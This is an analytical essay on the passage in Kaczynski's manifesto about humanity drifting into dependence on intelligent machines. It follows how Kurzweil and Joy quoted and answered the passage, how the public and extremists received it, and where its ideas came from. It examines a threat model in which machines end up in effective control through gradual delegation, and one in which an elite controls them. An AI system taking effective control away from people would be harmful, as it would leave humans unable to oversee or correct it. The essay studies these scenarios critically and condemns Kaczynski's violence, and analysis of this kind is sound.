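# Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto passage on human dependence on intelligent machines

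## What the passage says and how its argument works

Theodore Kaczynski (1942–2023) was an American mathematician who resigned an assistant professorship at Berkeley and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people: Hugh Scrutton, Thomas Mosser and Gilbert Murray. The bombs injured 23 others according to Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), or 24 according to the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008).

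In June 1995 Kaczynski sent The New York Times and The Washington Post a 35,000-word manuscript signed "FC" and threatened to kill again unless one of them printed it within three months. *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (McFadden, 1995) reports that the publishers agreed "for public safety reasons", on the advice of the Attorney General and the director of the FBI. The Post printed the full text on 19 September. The FBI hoped that a reader would recognise the author, and David Kaczynski did. He gave investigators his brother's old letters, the language matched that of the manuscript, and agents arrested Theodore Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. Theodore pleaded guilty in 1998 and spent the rest of his life in prison.

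In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, written under the name FC (1995), Kaczynski called the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race. He argued that no reform could stop technology from narrowing human freedom, and he advocated a revolution to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society. In paragraph 96 he wrote that to make a lasting impression on the public "we've had to kill people". The murders explain why the manifesto found readers, but neither they nor Kaczynski's state of mind determines whether a given argument in it is sound. Fleming, who worked through the journals and drafts that agents took from the cabin, found little evidence of psychosis or delusion.

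The manifesto discusses intelligent machines only briefly, late in the text (paragraphs 171 to 179). The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy later quoted the passage in paragraphs 172 to 174 to a much wider audience.

### Two futures

By paragraph 171, Kaczynski has already argued that industrial society may break down within decades and said that he hopes it will. He now supposes, for the sake of argument, that the system survives and its engineers get it to run smoothly, and he asks what life in it would be like. The passage is therefore about technology succeeding, and Kaczynski means it to rule out the objection that a little more progress would fix the problems progress has caused.

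In paragraph 172, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that "can do all things better than human beings can do them". Vast, organised systems of machines would then do all the work. People, he writes, might either let the machines make all their own decisions without human oversight or keep control over them.

### The dependence case

Kaczynski begins paragraph 173 by declining to guess how machines left to themselves would behave. He says only that the fate of the human race would be at their mercy. Then he takes up the obvious reply, that people would never be foolish enough to hand over all power. He is suggesting neither a voluntary handover nor a seizure of power by the machines. What he suggests is that humanity "might easily permit itself to drift" into dependence, in these steps:

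1. Society and its problems become more and more complex, while machines become more and more intelligent.
2. Decisions made by machines bring better results than decisions made by people.
3. For that reason, people let machines make more and more of their decisions for them.
4. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running may be so complex that human beings cannot make them intelligently. At that stage the machines are in effective control.
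5. People cannot simply turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

People in this sequence delegate to machines because delegation works, and none of them acts stupidly. The argument doesn't require the machines to have ambition, malice, or even a wish to stay switched on.

Steps 4 and 5 describe separate losses, and Kaczynski's argument depends on both. A patient may be unable to second-guess a surgeon but can still leave the hospital. Most city dwellers understand roughly what a water main does but could not live a week without one. People who lost only their understanding of the machines' decisions could shut the machines down and get by with difficulty, and people who lost only the ability to do without the machines could still overrule a decision they disliked.

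Kaczynski presents only one step as certain, which is that people "will" let machines decide more and more. He is more cautious about the others, saying that humanity "might easily" drift into dependence and that a stage where people cannot understand the decisions "may be reached".

Summaries of the passage tend to omit its argument about dependence. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019), a philosopher's critique of Kaczynski, presents the forecast as a choice between the eradication of humanity and life as domesticated animals, without mentioning dependence. In the manifesto, extermination comes up only in the next paragraph, where humans rather than machines carry it out.

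### The elite case

In paragraph 174, Kaczynski considers what happens if people keep control of the machines. The average man may run his own car or personal computer, he writes, but "a tiny elite" will control large systems of machines. He thinks this is already so, and in paragraph 67 he quotes a Harvard law professor's estimate that perhaps 500 or 1,000 people make the important decisions. He predicts that better techniques will give the elite more control over everyone else than it has now, and that everyone else will be superfluous, "a useless burden on the system", because human work will no longer be needed.

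What happens next depends on the elite's character. If its members are ruthless, they may exterminate the mass of humanity. If they are humane, they may use propaganda, or psychological or biological techniques, to reduce the birth rate until the mass of humanity dies out. Or they may be "soft-hearted liberals" who act as good shepherds. They would then meet everyone's physical needs, raise all children in psychologically healthy conditions, give everyone a hobby and send the dissatisfied for "treatment".

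Many readers would gladly choose the shepherds over the alternatives, but Kaczynski rejects them because of what he calls the power process, a supposed human need, "probably based in biology", that he sets out in paragraphs 33 to 44. It has four elements: having goals, making an effort to reach them, attaining at least some of them, and having some autonomy in doing so, which he thinks most people need, though perhaps not all. He counts belonging to a small group that sets its own course as enough autonomy, but not following rigid orders from above.

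Comfort alone does not meet this need. Kaczynski imagines a man who can have anything he wants just by wishing for it. He expects the man to enjoy himself at first, then become bored, demoralised and perhaps clinically depressed. Under the shepherds, everybody would be in a similar position but could not even choose the wishes. The wholesome hobbies do not help, because they are what Kaczynski calls surrogate activities, which are aimed at goals that people invent merely to have something to work toward. So the shepherds would have to alter people biologically or psychologically to remove the need for the power process or redirect it into something harmless.

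For the third outcome, Kaczynski's argument shifts from suffering to a value judgement that no finding about human psychology could overturn. Once the elite has engineered the need away, nobody suffers from its frustration, and he concedes that the altered people "may be happy". But he objects that they would not be free and would have been reduced to the status of domestic animals. This follows from his definition of freedom in paragraph 94, under which a person is unfree if anyone else holds power over them, however benevolently. It also matches paragraph 86, where he says he would oppose industrial society even if most people in it were well satisfied.

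The dependence argument does not rely on the power process in this way. A reader who thinks Kaczynski's psychology is nonsense can still ask whether people will gradually become unable to take decisions back from machines.

### If AI fails, and what Kaczynski concludes

Paragraph 175 considers what happens if computer scientists never develop artificial intelligence. Machines still take over more and more of the simpler tasks, which leaves a growing surplus of workers at the lower levels of ability. Those who keep their jobs need ever more training and must be ever more reliable and docile, "like cells of a giant organism". Society might encourage fierce competition for prestige, but very few people would ever reach positions of power.

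In paragraph 176, Kaczynski allows that the scenarios he has described might be combined. For example, machines might do the work of practical importance while people keep busy shining each other's shoes, driving each other around in taxis and waiting on each other's tables. He finds this contemptible and doubts that it would satisfy many people. He thinks they would turn to drugs, crime, cults or hate groups unless someone engineered them to fit such a life.

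In paragraph 162 of the manifesto, Kaczynski expects the industrial system either to gain enough control over human behaviour to survive or to break down within 40 to 100 years, which is 2035 to 2095 if counted from 1995. This range is not a date for intelligent machines. In paragraph 177 he calls it "overwhelmingly probable" that, if the system survives that long, individuals will depend more than ever on large organisations, their physical and mental traits will be engineered to a significant extent, and wild nature will be reduced to supervised remnants. He does not include machines in effective control among these features. They appear in his scenarios, which he says do not exhaust the possibilities, though he can think of no plausible one that is more palatable.

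Kaczynski concludes in paragraph 179 that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences". This conclusion depends on much more than his argument about dependence. It also requires his claim that every scenario is bad, and his earlier claim that reform cannot produce a better one.

### The earlier paragraphs that carry the weight

In paragraph 173, Kaczynski gives almost no support for his claim that people might drift into dependence on machines. He argues for it some fifty paragraphs earlier, in a general account of how people come to depend on technology, using the car as his main example.

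Kaczynski writes in paragraph 127 that motor vehicles took nothing from anyone when they first appeared, since a person who preferred to walk could still do so. But as cars multiplied, cities spread out until most people no longer lived within walking distance of work and shops and had to drive or take public transport. He concludes that a technology introduced as an option "does not necessarily REMAIN optional". In paragraph 129 he adds that once people and the system as a whole depend on an innovation, they can give it up only for a more advanced one. Writing in 1995, he asks the reader to imagine what would happen if computers were eliminated.

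Two earlier paragraphs probably explain why Kaczynski thinks nobody stops the process. In paragraph 153 he argues that each advance, considered by itself, appears beneficial, or at least less bad than going without it. In paragraph 159 he argues that people would resist if someone tried to introduce the whole change at once, but that a long sequence of small advances will meet "no rational and effective public resistance". Both paragraphs are about the control of human behaviour through drugs, schooling and gene therapy. Kaczynski never says in paragraph 173 that he is applying the same reasoning to machine decisions, but the fit is close enough that he very probably was.

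The closest parallel to paragraph 173 elsewhere in the manifesto is a note FC attached to paragraph 128. In it, Mr. A is playing chess while a grandmaster looks over his shoulder. The grandmaster does Mr. A a favour by pointing out one good move, but if he points out every move, Mr. A no longer has any reason to play, even though each suggestion is still a favour. The analogy shows how good advice can add up to a loss, but it leaves out the lock-in described in paragraph 173, since Mr. A can tell the grandmaster to be quiet and choose his own moves again.

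### An invented example: the electricity grid

The following case is invented, and so is every number in it. It puts the lock-in back.

An electricity company employs 200 trained operators, who make 100,000 important decisions a year about which lines to load and which plants to start. They get 10 in every 10,000 wrong, while a new machine gets 2 wrong. An error costs $100,000 on average, and an operator costs $100,000 a year.

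Each year the company gives the machine another tenth of the decisions, or 10,000, and does not replace 20 operators who retire. Errors on those decisions fall from 10 to 2, which saves $800,000 a year, and the unfilled posts save another $2 million. Each step therefore saves $2.8 million a year, and customers get fewer blackouts.

Meanwhile, engineers connect more small generators and batteries to the grid because the machine can balance far more of them than people could. As a result, running the grid by hand would take 20 more operators each year than the year before. Training each operator takes three years and costs $500,000.

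| Year | Decisions made by the machine | Trained operators left | Operators needed to run the grid by hand | Cost of training the missing operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200 | 200 | $0 |
| 3 | 30% | 140 | 260 | $60 million |
| 6 | 60% | 80 | 320 | $120 million |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 400 | $200 million |

The cost of going back rises by $20 million a year, but nobody budgets for it because nobody plans to go back. Even a cautious manager who saw a one-in-ten chance of ever having to go back would count only $2 million against each step, and the step would still pay for itself within a year.

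By year ten, the lack of trained operators is a bigger problem than the $200 million. Recruits need three years of training, and the company has no working operator left to teach them. If it switched the machine off, the lights would go out immediately, and pumps and hospitals would lose power. No one at any meeting proposed a grid that people cannot run, but the managers created one through ten decisions, each of them right on the figures they had.

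A regulator could prevent the slide into dependence by requiring the company to keep enough practised staff to run the grid by hand. This would cost $20 million a year in wages at first and $40 million by year ten. The slide happens only if nobody is willing to insist on such a rule, or if the rule does not last.

### What Kaczynski assumes without defending

Kaczynski believes that rules about who may switch off a machine do not last. In paragraph 133 he says that all social arrangements are transitory while technical advances are permanent within a given civilisation, and he points to the weakening of environmental law in the 1990s. In paragraph 106 he goes further and denies that people ever rationally choose the form of their society. But he calls the historical principles behind these arguments "rules of thumb" with exceptions, and he never explains why rules about switching off machines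 would not be among the exceptions.

Other premises get even less support. He writes of "better results" as if everybody agreed on what better means. People more or less agree on this for a power grid, but often do not for a court or a finance ministry, and it is unclear that they would delegate decisions because of results whose value they dispute. He also assumes that people will hand over the decision itself, though they might instead take the machine's advice and keep a veto. In a note to paragraph 42, he helps his case by observing that most people hate facing difficult questions and lean on others to settle them, but he also says, less helpfully for his case, that they still want access to their leaders and some influence over what is decided.

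People depend on cars, but cars do not decide where cities should go. To argue from cars to intelligent machines, Kaczynski has to assume that dependence on a tool and dependence on a decision-maker work the same way and are equally hard to undo.

In the elite case, Kaczynski assumes that people whose work nobody needs will also have no political power, and that votes, property and law will not give them any. He also does not consider whether the dependence case would apply to the elite. Its members would face the same growing complexity and the same temptation to let the machines decide, so their control might eventually pass to the machines. In a more general forecast in paragraph 163, he says that even the few people with real power will have very limited freedom, but he never connects this to the machines.

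Finally, Kaczynski ranks freedom above welfare. Moen objects that Kaczynski's conclusions depend on ethical standards that he neither makes explicit nor supports. It is a little harsh to say that he doesn't make them explicit, since he defines freedom in paragraph 94 and says in paragraph 168 that to "many of us" freedom and dignity matter more than a long life. It is fair to say that he doesn't support them, since nothing in paragraphs 171 to 179 would change the mind of someone who would rather be safe and well looked after than in charge.

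## How Kurzweil and Joy quoted the passage, and how the public has received it

Most people who have read paragraphs 172 to 174 probably found them in a hopeful book about machines by Ray Kurzweil, or in a worried essay by Bill Joy, who had read the book, rather than in the manifesto. Both men quoted the three paragraphs in full, took them seriously and rejected Kaczynski's remedy, but neither discussed the dependence case at length.

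### Kurzweil's quotation and his answer

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the memory and speed of the human brain by about 2020, and that people would later merge with them. He ends a chapter on the computers of his day with a section called "The New Luddite Challenge", after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The section opens with the passage, without introduction, and gives Kaczynski's name only beneath it. Kurzweil also puts the names under the short mottoes that open his chapters, so he may not have planned a surprise. But this quotation is much longer, and readers of the printed book had to turn the page to learn who wrote it, as Joy remarked in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

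Kurzweil copied the text almost exactly. His version has people letting machines make "more" of their decisions instead of the manifesto's "more and more", so it sounds a little less relentless. Joy's text differs from Kurzweil's by a few words near the end, but the meaning is the same.

Where Kurzweil starts and stops the quotation matters more. He begins after paragraph 171, so his readers don't learn that Kaczynski hoped the industrial system would break down and was only supposing that it survived. He stops before the paragraphs in which Kaczynski considers a future without artificial intelligence and then concludes that people should dump the system. Read alone, the three paragraphs could have been written by a forecaster with no agenda. They also mention "the power process" without explaining it, and leave out the earlier argument about cars, the closest Kaczynski comes to giving evidence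 for the drift into dependence on machines.

Kurzweil corrects the first impression within a few pages by naming the manifesto and telling his readers that Kaczynski wants a return to nature. He grants that Kaczynski makes a compelling case about the damage done by industrialisation, but calls the proposed alternative "neither compelling nor feasible", since there are too many people and too little nature left. This is a reasonable answer to paragraph 179, but it doesn't address paragraph 173. People could be unable to give up technology, as Kurzweil thinks they are, and still drift into accepting whatever the machines decide.

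Kurzweil comes closer to addressing the passage when he writes about work. He reports that 12 million Americans had jobs in 1870, about a third of the civilian population, and that 126 million, about two thirds, had them by 1998. In his account, automation removed low-skill jobs and created better ones that required more skill. He then asks what will happen when jobs require more skill than any human has, and answers that the species will have to merge with its technology. He therefore accepts Kaczynski's supposition that machines will outdo people, and disputes only that people will stay as they are.

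Merging with machines might stop the drift into dependence, because people who could think as well as the machines could understand the machines' decisions and overrule the bad ones. But nobody can easily switch off a machine that does part of their own thinking. In Kurzweil's forecast for 2099, people without neural implants cannot take a meaningful part in conversation with people who have them. Kaczynski could have used this, along with the car, as an example of a technology that starts out optional and becomes necessary.

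Kurzweil follows the chapter with a conversation between himself and an imagined reader, in which he briefly discusses the dependence case directly. The reader asks whether people aren't already dependent, given what would happen if all the computers stopped. Kurzweil replies that they are "certainly there with regard to the dependence", but that machines are not yet intelligent enough for the rest. On this view, people in 1999 depended on computers but could still overrule them.

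Kurzweil also says he was surprised by how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He quotes paragraph 121, in which Kaczynski argues that modern technology is a single system, so nobody can keep advanced medicine and throw away the rest, and comments, "So far, so good." He disagrees with Kaczynski about whether the bad parts outweigh the good. He thinks the gains, above all the chance to expand the human mind, are worth the risk, but concedes that he cannot easily demonstrate this belief. He answers "Yeah, basically" when the reader asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for a spiritual quest.

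Kurzweil's imagined reader is uneasy about giving a murderer so much space. Kurzweil condemns the bombings and says he is glad that Kaczynski is in prison, but he thinks terrorism works, because some people who see an extreme act wonder whether a milder version of the terrorist's views might be right. Moen also worries, in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, that discussing ideas spread by violence may help make violence an effective way of spreading ideas.

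### Joy's essay

Joy was a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during Telecosm, a conference run by George Gilder. Kurzweil was arguing with the philosopher John Searle, who denied that robots could be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy a partial preprint of the book, and Joy found the quotation from Kaczynski the most troubling thing in it.

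One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. Even so, he writes that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt he had to confront it. He endorses nothing else in the manifesto. He calls Kaczynski a Luddite but does not mention Kaczynski's call for revolution.

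Joy reads the passage as a warning about unintended consequences. He compares it with the overuse of antibiotics, which led to resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which led to resistant mosquitoes. The comparison is loose because resistance stops antibiotics and DDT from working, whereas the machines in paragraph 173 keep working, which is why people cannot give them up.

Joy then handed his friends Kurzweil's book, let them read the passage and watched them discover who had written it. This is a good test of whether people judge an argument by its author, but Joy doesn't report how anyone reacted.

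At about the same time, Joy was reading *Robot*, by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, and found it "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec recalls that when a land bridge joined the Americas, northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He expects superior robots to do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what humans could afford, and people would die out. Governments might prevent this for a long time by taxing the robot industries and using the money to support people.

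Moravec supports Kaczynski's pessimism more than his argument. The people in Moravec's story die because robots outbid them, not because they have come to rely on machines. They do become superfluous, as in paragraph 174, but no elite controls the robots. Moravec's suggestion about taxes depends on people keeping political power after they have lost their economic value, a possibility Kaczynski never considers.

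Joy next flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis, cofounder of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about Kurzweil's prospect of merging with robots, so it would be unfair to treat this as his considered reply to Kaczynski. As a reply, it would concede a good deal. Kaczynski also expects the changes to come gradually and thinks this is why nobody will resist them, though he and Hillis disagree about whether getting used to a change makes it acceptable.

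### From dependence to self-replication

Joy keeps one element of Kaczynski's reasoning when he writes that in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger. Kaczynski argues much the same in paragraphs 153 and 159.

Joy, by contrast, fears that engineered organisms, robots and nanobots (machines built on the scale of molecules) might copy themselves. He points out that a bomb goes off only once, while one robot can become many. An artificial plague, or a swarm of tiny machines that consumed the living world, might spread before anyone could stop it. Making nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy thinks knowledge alone will be enough for the new technologies, so small groups or even individuals could cause vast destruction. He also thought computers might be powerful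 enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

Kaczynski's dependence case has no villain, and the villains in his elite case are the few people who run the machines. Joy's villain could be anyone with the right knowledge and a grievance. Kaczynski, whose argument had alarmed Joy, becomes an example of this danger when Joy remarks that we are lucky he was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

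Joy considers two ways to escape the danger and rejects both. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. Defensive shields could be as harmful as the things they were meant to stop. For example, an artificial immune system against runaway nanobots might attack the biosphere. He sees relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, meaning that we limit the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He is encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, and by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He also recalls that the United Nations never adopted the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of nuclear work.

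Somebody would have to check that laboratories and companies complied, which Joy argues gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that inspectors can measure, and governments could confine military research to national laboratories. But companies develop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and the same work may have civilian and military uses. So Joy wants inspection on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, with new protection for intellectual property. He also wants scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. He expects strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

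Relinquishment would be a poor remedy for dependence by Joy's own test. Inspectors can look for a forbidden pathogen, but they would find no forbidden knowledge at an electricity company that gradually hands its decisions to a machine. A rule about keeping practised staff would address dependence more directly, but Joy proposes no such rule.

### The replies to Joy

Some of the press focused on the Unabomber rather than Joy's argument. In *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, the technology site The Register complained that "sensationalists", or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the quotation although Joy's thesis was about other risks. The complaint is fair, since most of the essay is about self-replication, but Joy did put the quotation near the beginning. The Register also thought his verification scheme impractical and doubted that a robotic world would arrive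 within a lifetime, if at all. It speculated that someone might one day prove that no machine can be more intelligent than its inventor, which is hard to defend after the mathematics AI produced in 2026.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) answered that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. This is hard to reconcile with his approval of paragraph 121, because if nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the bad, it is unclear what the guidelines would achieve. If guidelines can make a real difference, then Kaczynski's case against reform is weaker than Kurzweil had allowed. In the book, the imagined reader raises the same difficulty, and Kurzweil replies that nobody will stop technology but people can still influence its direction. That position is coherent, but it needs some account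 of which directions remain open, and calling the developments inevitable does little to provide one.

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply first published on Extropy.org, also calls relinquishment unrealistic and accuses Joy of ignoring earlier thinking about future technologies. Joy had anticipated this criticism in his essay, where he describes people telling him that experts had written about it all before. He answers that knowing about a danger is no reason not to act on it.

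Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that people cannot judge in advance which technologies to relinquish. In the excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he observes that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If Dertouzos is right, Joy cannot draw up his list of technologies to relinquish, and Kaczynski cannot know that every future with intelligent machines is a bad one. But the point also helps Kaczynski a little, because people who cannot judge a technology beforehand cannot knowingly choose its consequences.

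John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid made the objection that bears most directly on the passage, although they aimed it at Joy. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accept that self-replicating technologies are a serious problem but argue that technological prophets have tunnel vision. In their view, the prophets overlook the society around a technology, and so exaggerate threats, underestimate solutions and see the road ahead as unavoidable. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recall that in the 1950s enthusiasts predicted a miniature nuclear power plant in every house and the death of the city, while pessimists foresaw a nuclear apocalypse.

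This is a good reply to anyone who thinks technology follows a fixed course, and Kaczynski comes close to thinking so when he says that technical advances last and social arrangements do not. It is less effective against the drift into dependence. The household reactor never came into use, whereas Kaczynski supposes that intelligent machines are developed and work well. His account of cars also gives society a role, since people came to need cars by adapting to them. To answer paragraph 173, one would have to show that societies also adapt in ways that keep a technology optional.

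Joy's essay has lasted better than most of the replies. More than two decades later, the newsletter Faster, Please! suggested its publication as the symbolic moment when optimism about technology gave way to pessimism. But readers remember the essay as Joy's warning, so their interest in it is not good evidence of what they think of Kaczynski's three paragraphs.

### The passage as a quotation about AI

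The passage had also begun to circulate as a prediction in its own right. In 2001 Slashdot's *A.I. and the Future* set it beside the visions of Kurzweil and the film director Steven Spielberg, and reported that Kaczynski predicted humanity "will easily drift" into dependence, where he had written "might". Much later, the writer Rob Toews included the passage in a list of quotations about AI for Forbes, and Smith discussed it in *Comments on AI Quotes*. Smith's quotation begins partway through paragraph 173, after the sentence in which Kaczynski says he means neither that humans would voluntarily hand power to the machines nor that the machines would seize it. Without that sentence, readers could easily miss how the argument differs from a story about a robot revolt.

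Feral House opened Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery* (2010), a collection that includes the manifesto, with a note saying that "technophiles" such as Kurzweil and Joy had expressed their regard for his writing. The note then quotes Joy, but replaces "this single passage", in which he saw some merit, with "[Kaczynski's writing]". It also omits, without an ellipsis, the sentence in which Joy calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane. These changes make a narrow and reluctant concession read as a recommendation of the whole book. Kaczynski may have had no part in this, since he says in an author's note that he has no control over how the publisher promotes the book and expects to find some of the promotion offensive.

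In his foreword, Kaczynski treats Joy more accurately but just as selectively. He cites Joy, the astronomer Martin Rees and the judge Richard Posner to show that fear of technological progress is not eccentric, and he says correctly that they worry mainly about physical disaster and about machines supplanting people. He doesn't mention Joy's call for relinquishment. He asserts that nobody can control, restrain or guide the development of the technological system, and that only its collapse can avert disaster. He was harsher on Kurzweil, whom he later attacked along with other "techies" in *The Techies' Wet Dreams*.

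### The manifesto's readers and the extremists

Since Kaczynski's death in June 2023, most commentators have discussed the manifesto as a whole rather than judging its paragraphs about machines. Current Affairs' *The Tragedy of the Unabomber* (2023) calls his criticism of environmental destruction and out-of-control technology incisive, and his methods abhorrent and useless. O'Neill (2023), in *Everyone’s as bonkers as the Unabomber now*, finds the manifesto deranged and is dismayed by how mainstream it sounds, but he is referring to environmental protesters who denounce the Industrial Revolution. Blaze Media came closer to the passage about a year after Kaczynski's death, when it described people in and around the technology industry reconsidering him amid fears that control over AI could become either excessive or inadequate. Those two fears correspond roughly to the elite case and the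 dependence case.

Extremists have also drawn on Kaczynski. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre, finds that the far right, including eco-fascists drawn to his hostility to modernity, has increasingly co-opted him, although he did not advocate white supremacism. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), by Jordyn Abrams, calls him the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism and describes AI as a new focus for it. Abrams traces his influence to his claims, made throughout the manifesto, that the industrial system is beyond human control and that people are badly adapted to it. She does not single out the passage on machines. She also cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association doesn't establish that the fear causes the support,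 or that those adults have read Kaczynski.

Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that a violent reaction against machines was "a strong possibility" in the coming century. His own rhetoric may have added to that risk. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Kurzweil called the advance of technology inexorable and Kaczynski told his readers that reform was hopeless, which leaves people who believe both with few peaceful options to consider.

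The case of Luigi Mangione drew new attention to Kaczynski. According to Sagar's *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* (2026), Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on 4 December 2024. In January 2024 he had posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas on the book site Goodreads. In private journals he criticised Kaczynski for killing indiscriminately, which he thought would alienate ordinary people, and he favoured targeted assassinations. Sagar thinks nobody will ever know how far Kaczynski influenced him. Mangione's choice of a health insurance executive also fits poorly with Kaczynski's aim of bringing down industrial technology. Nothing in Sagar's account connects Mangione with the passage on machines.

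Sagar reports a recent episode that is closer to the passage. In November 2026, after Anthropic's AI model Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a letter by Kaczynski spread widely online because he had predicted in it that AI would end human-centred mathematics. The letter is a separate text, but the people who shared it were responding to the supposition that opens paragraph 172, that machines will do everything better than human beings. They had just seen this happen in mathematics, Kaczynski's own subject.

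Sagar himself is hostile. He sees in both Kaczynski and Mangione a gifted student of technical subjects who concluded that human beings are badly adapted to modern technology and that violence was an appropriate response. He grants that such students are not fated to become murderers, but he warns that something has gone seriously wrong with a worldview "only a few premises away" from the Unabomber's. Whether that is so depends on which premises separate the two. Joy accepted some of the reasoning in the passage and proposed treaties and inspections. To move from Joy's position to bombing, a reader would also have to believe that no reform can work, that collapse is better than any future with the machines, and that killing strangers is an acceptable way to be heard.

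## Where the argument came from and how Kaczynski later changed it

Early readers of the manifesto had to guess its sources from resemblances to other works, but Fleming could check them in Kaczynski's papers. The University of Michigan opened its collection in 2000, which includes copies of much of what the FBI took from his cabin and letters he wrote in prison up to the late 2010s. In 2021 Pennsylvania Western University opened a second collection, donated by James Fitzgerald, a former FBI agent who had worked on the case.

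### What the archives show

Fleming asks whether a supposed source's concepts fit together as Kaczynski's do, and whether Kaczynski actually got his ideas there. Similarity alone can't settle the second question. The historian Peter Staudenmaier, for example, places the manifesto in a German right-wing tradition of hostility to industrial civilisation, alongside Oswald Spengler. Fleming found no sign that Kaczynski had read or even knew of Spengler, and Staudenmaier doesn't claim a direct influence. Dates rule out other candidates, such as the radical environmentalists of Earth First!, whom Kaczynski first heard of in about 1987, after nearly a decade of bombings.

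Fleming traces the critique of technology mainly to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and the ideas of the power process and surrogate activities to the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, a wiki article, names the books as Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954), Morris's *The Human Zoo* (1969) and Seligman's *Helplessness* (1975). It also lists documents that Fleming cited in an earlier paper, including Kaczynski's undated notes on Seligman's book and a 1972 essay in which he refers to Ellul's. A photocopied Ellul text with Kaczynski's annotations is weaker evidence of influence, since it seems to date from after his arrest.

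This method is better at confirming an influence than ruling one out, because someone can read a library book without making a note of it. Still, Fleming had records of Kaczynski's reading spanning more than fifty years, far more than most historians of ideas get.

Morris and Seligman matter mostly for the elite case. Morris compared people in cities to animals in zoos, which are fed and safe but have to find substitutes for the struggle to survive. Seligman and his colleagues gave dogs inescapable electric shocks and found that many of them later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. He thought people might similarly become depressed when they learn that nothing they do makes a difference. Both ideas appear in Kaczynski's objection to the good shepherds, under whom people would have hobbies instead of needs and no say in what happens to them. But Seligman's dogs suffered, and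 the shepherds would hurt nobody, so the experiments alone cannot show that people would be miserable in their care.

Ellul matters for the dependence case.

### Ellul's claim about technique

Ellul used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including ways of running an office, teaching a class or swaying a crowd as well as the use of machines. As The Tyee (2018) summarises him, technique reduces every action to the "one best way", builds on itself at an increasing rate and cannot be reversed. Ellul also calls it autonomous, meaning that it drives social, political and economic change by its own logic. Once people find one method more efficient than another, they have little choice left, and whoever insists on the other method falls behind. The prelude to *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society* (Lewis, 2024) highlights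 Ellul's idea that man is adapted to the machine as well as the machine to man.

UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming's five-point outline of the manifesto. The first point, which comes almost entirely from Ellul, is that modern technology is an indivisible and self-perpetuating system outside human control. In a 2007 preface to *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski narrowed this claim. He accepts that people can decide what to do with a particular item of technology at a particular time, but not that they can steer technology as a whole. A town banning cars from its high street would therefore not refute his claim.

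The dependence case applies Ellul's claim to decision-making. People hand decisions to machines because the machines get better results, just as Ellul's managers adopt whichever method is most efficient, and nobody seizes power in either account. Ellul is gloomier in one way. He thinks people can lose control even while they still make every decision themselves, because they judge each one by its efficiency.

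Ellul's managers could still, in principle, choose to be inefficient, as several countries do by keeping trial by jury, which is slow and expensive. Kaczynski adds a stage at which it would be too late for people to change their minds, because they could no longer make the decisions themselves or survive without the machines. This turns a claim about how people think into a claim about what they can do, which is easier to test.

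None of the three books is mainly about machines that make decisions. Kaczynski may have taken that part of his argument from science fiction or AI researchers' predictions, or thought of it himself.

### Butler, Forster and Wiener

Samuel Butler, E. M. Forster and Norbert Wiener worried about intelligent or indispensable machines long before 1995, but they are best treated as writers who had similar thoughts, not as influences on Kaczynski. Fleming does not count any of them among Kaczynski's sources. Kaczynski does mention Butler in the 2007 preface, as someone who foreshadowed the autonomy of technology in the 1860s, but this was twelve years after the manifesto, and his note cites a work by an author called Jones instead of Butler's own writing.

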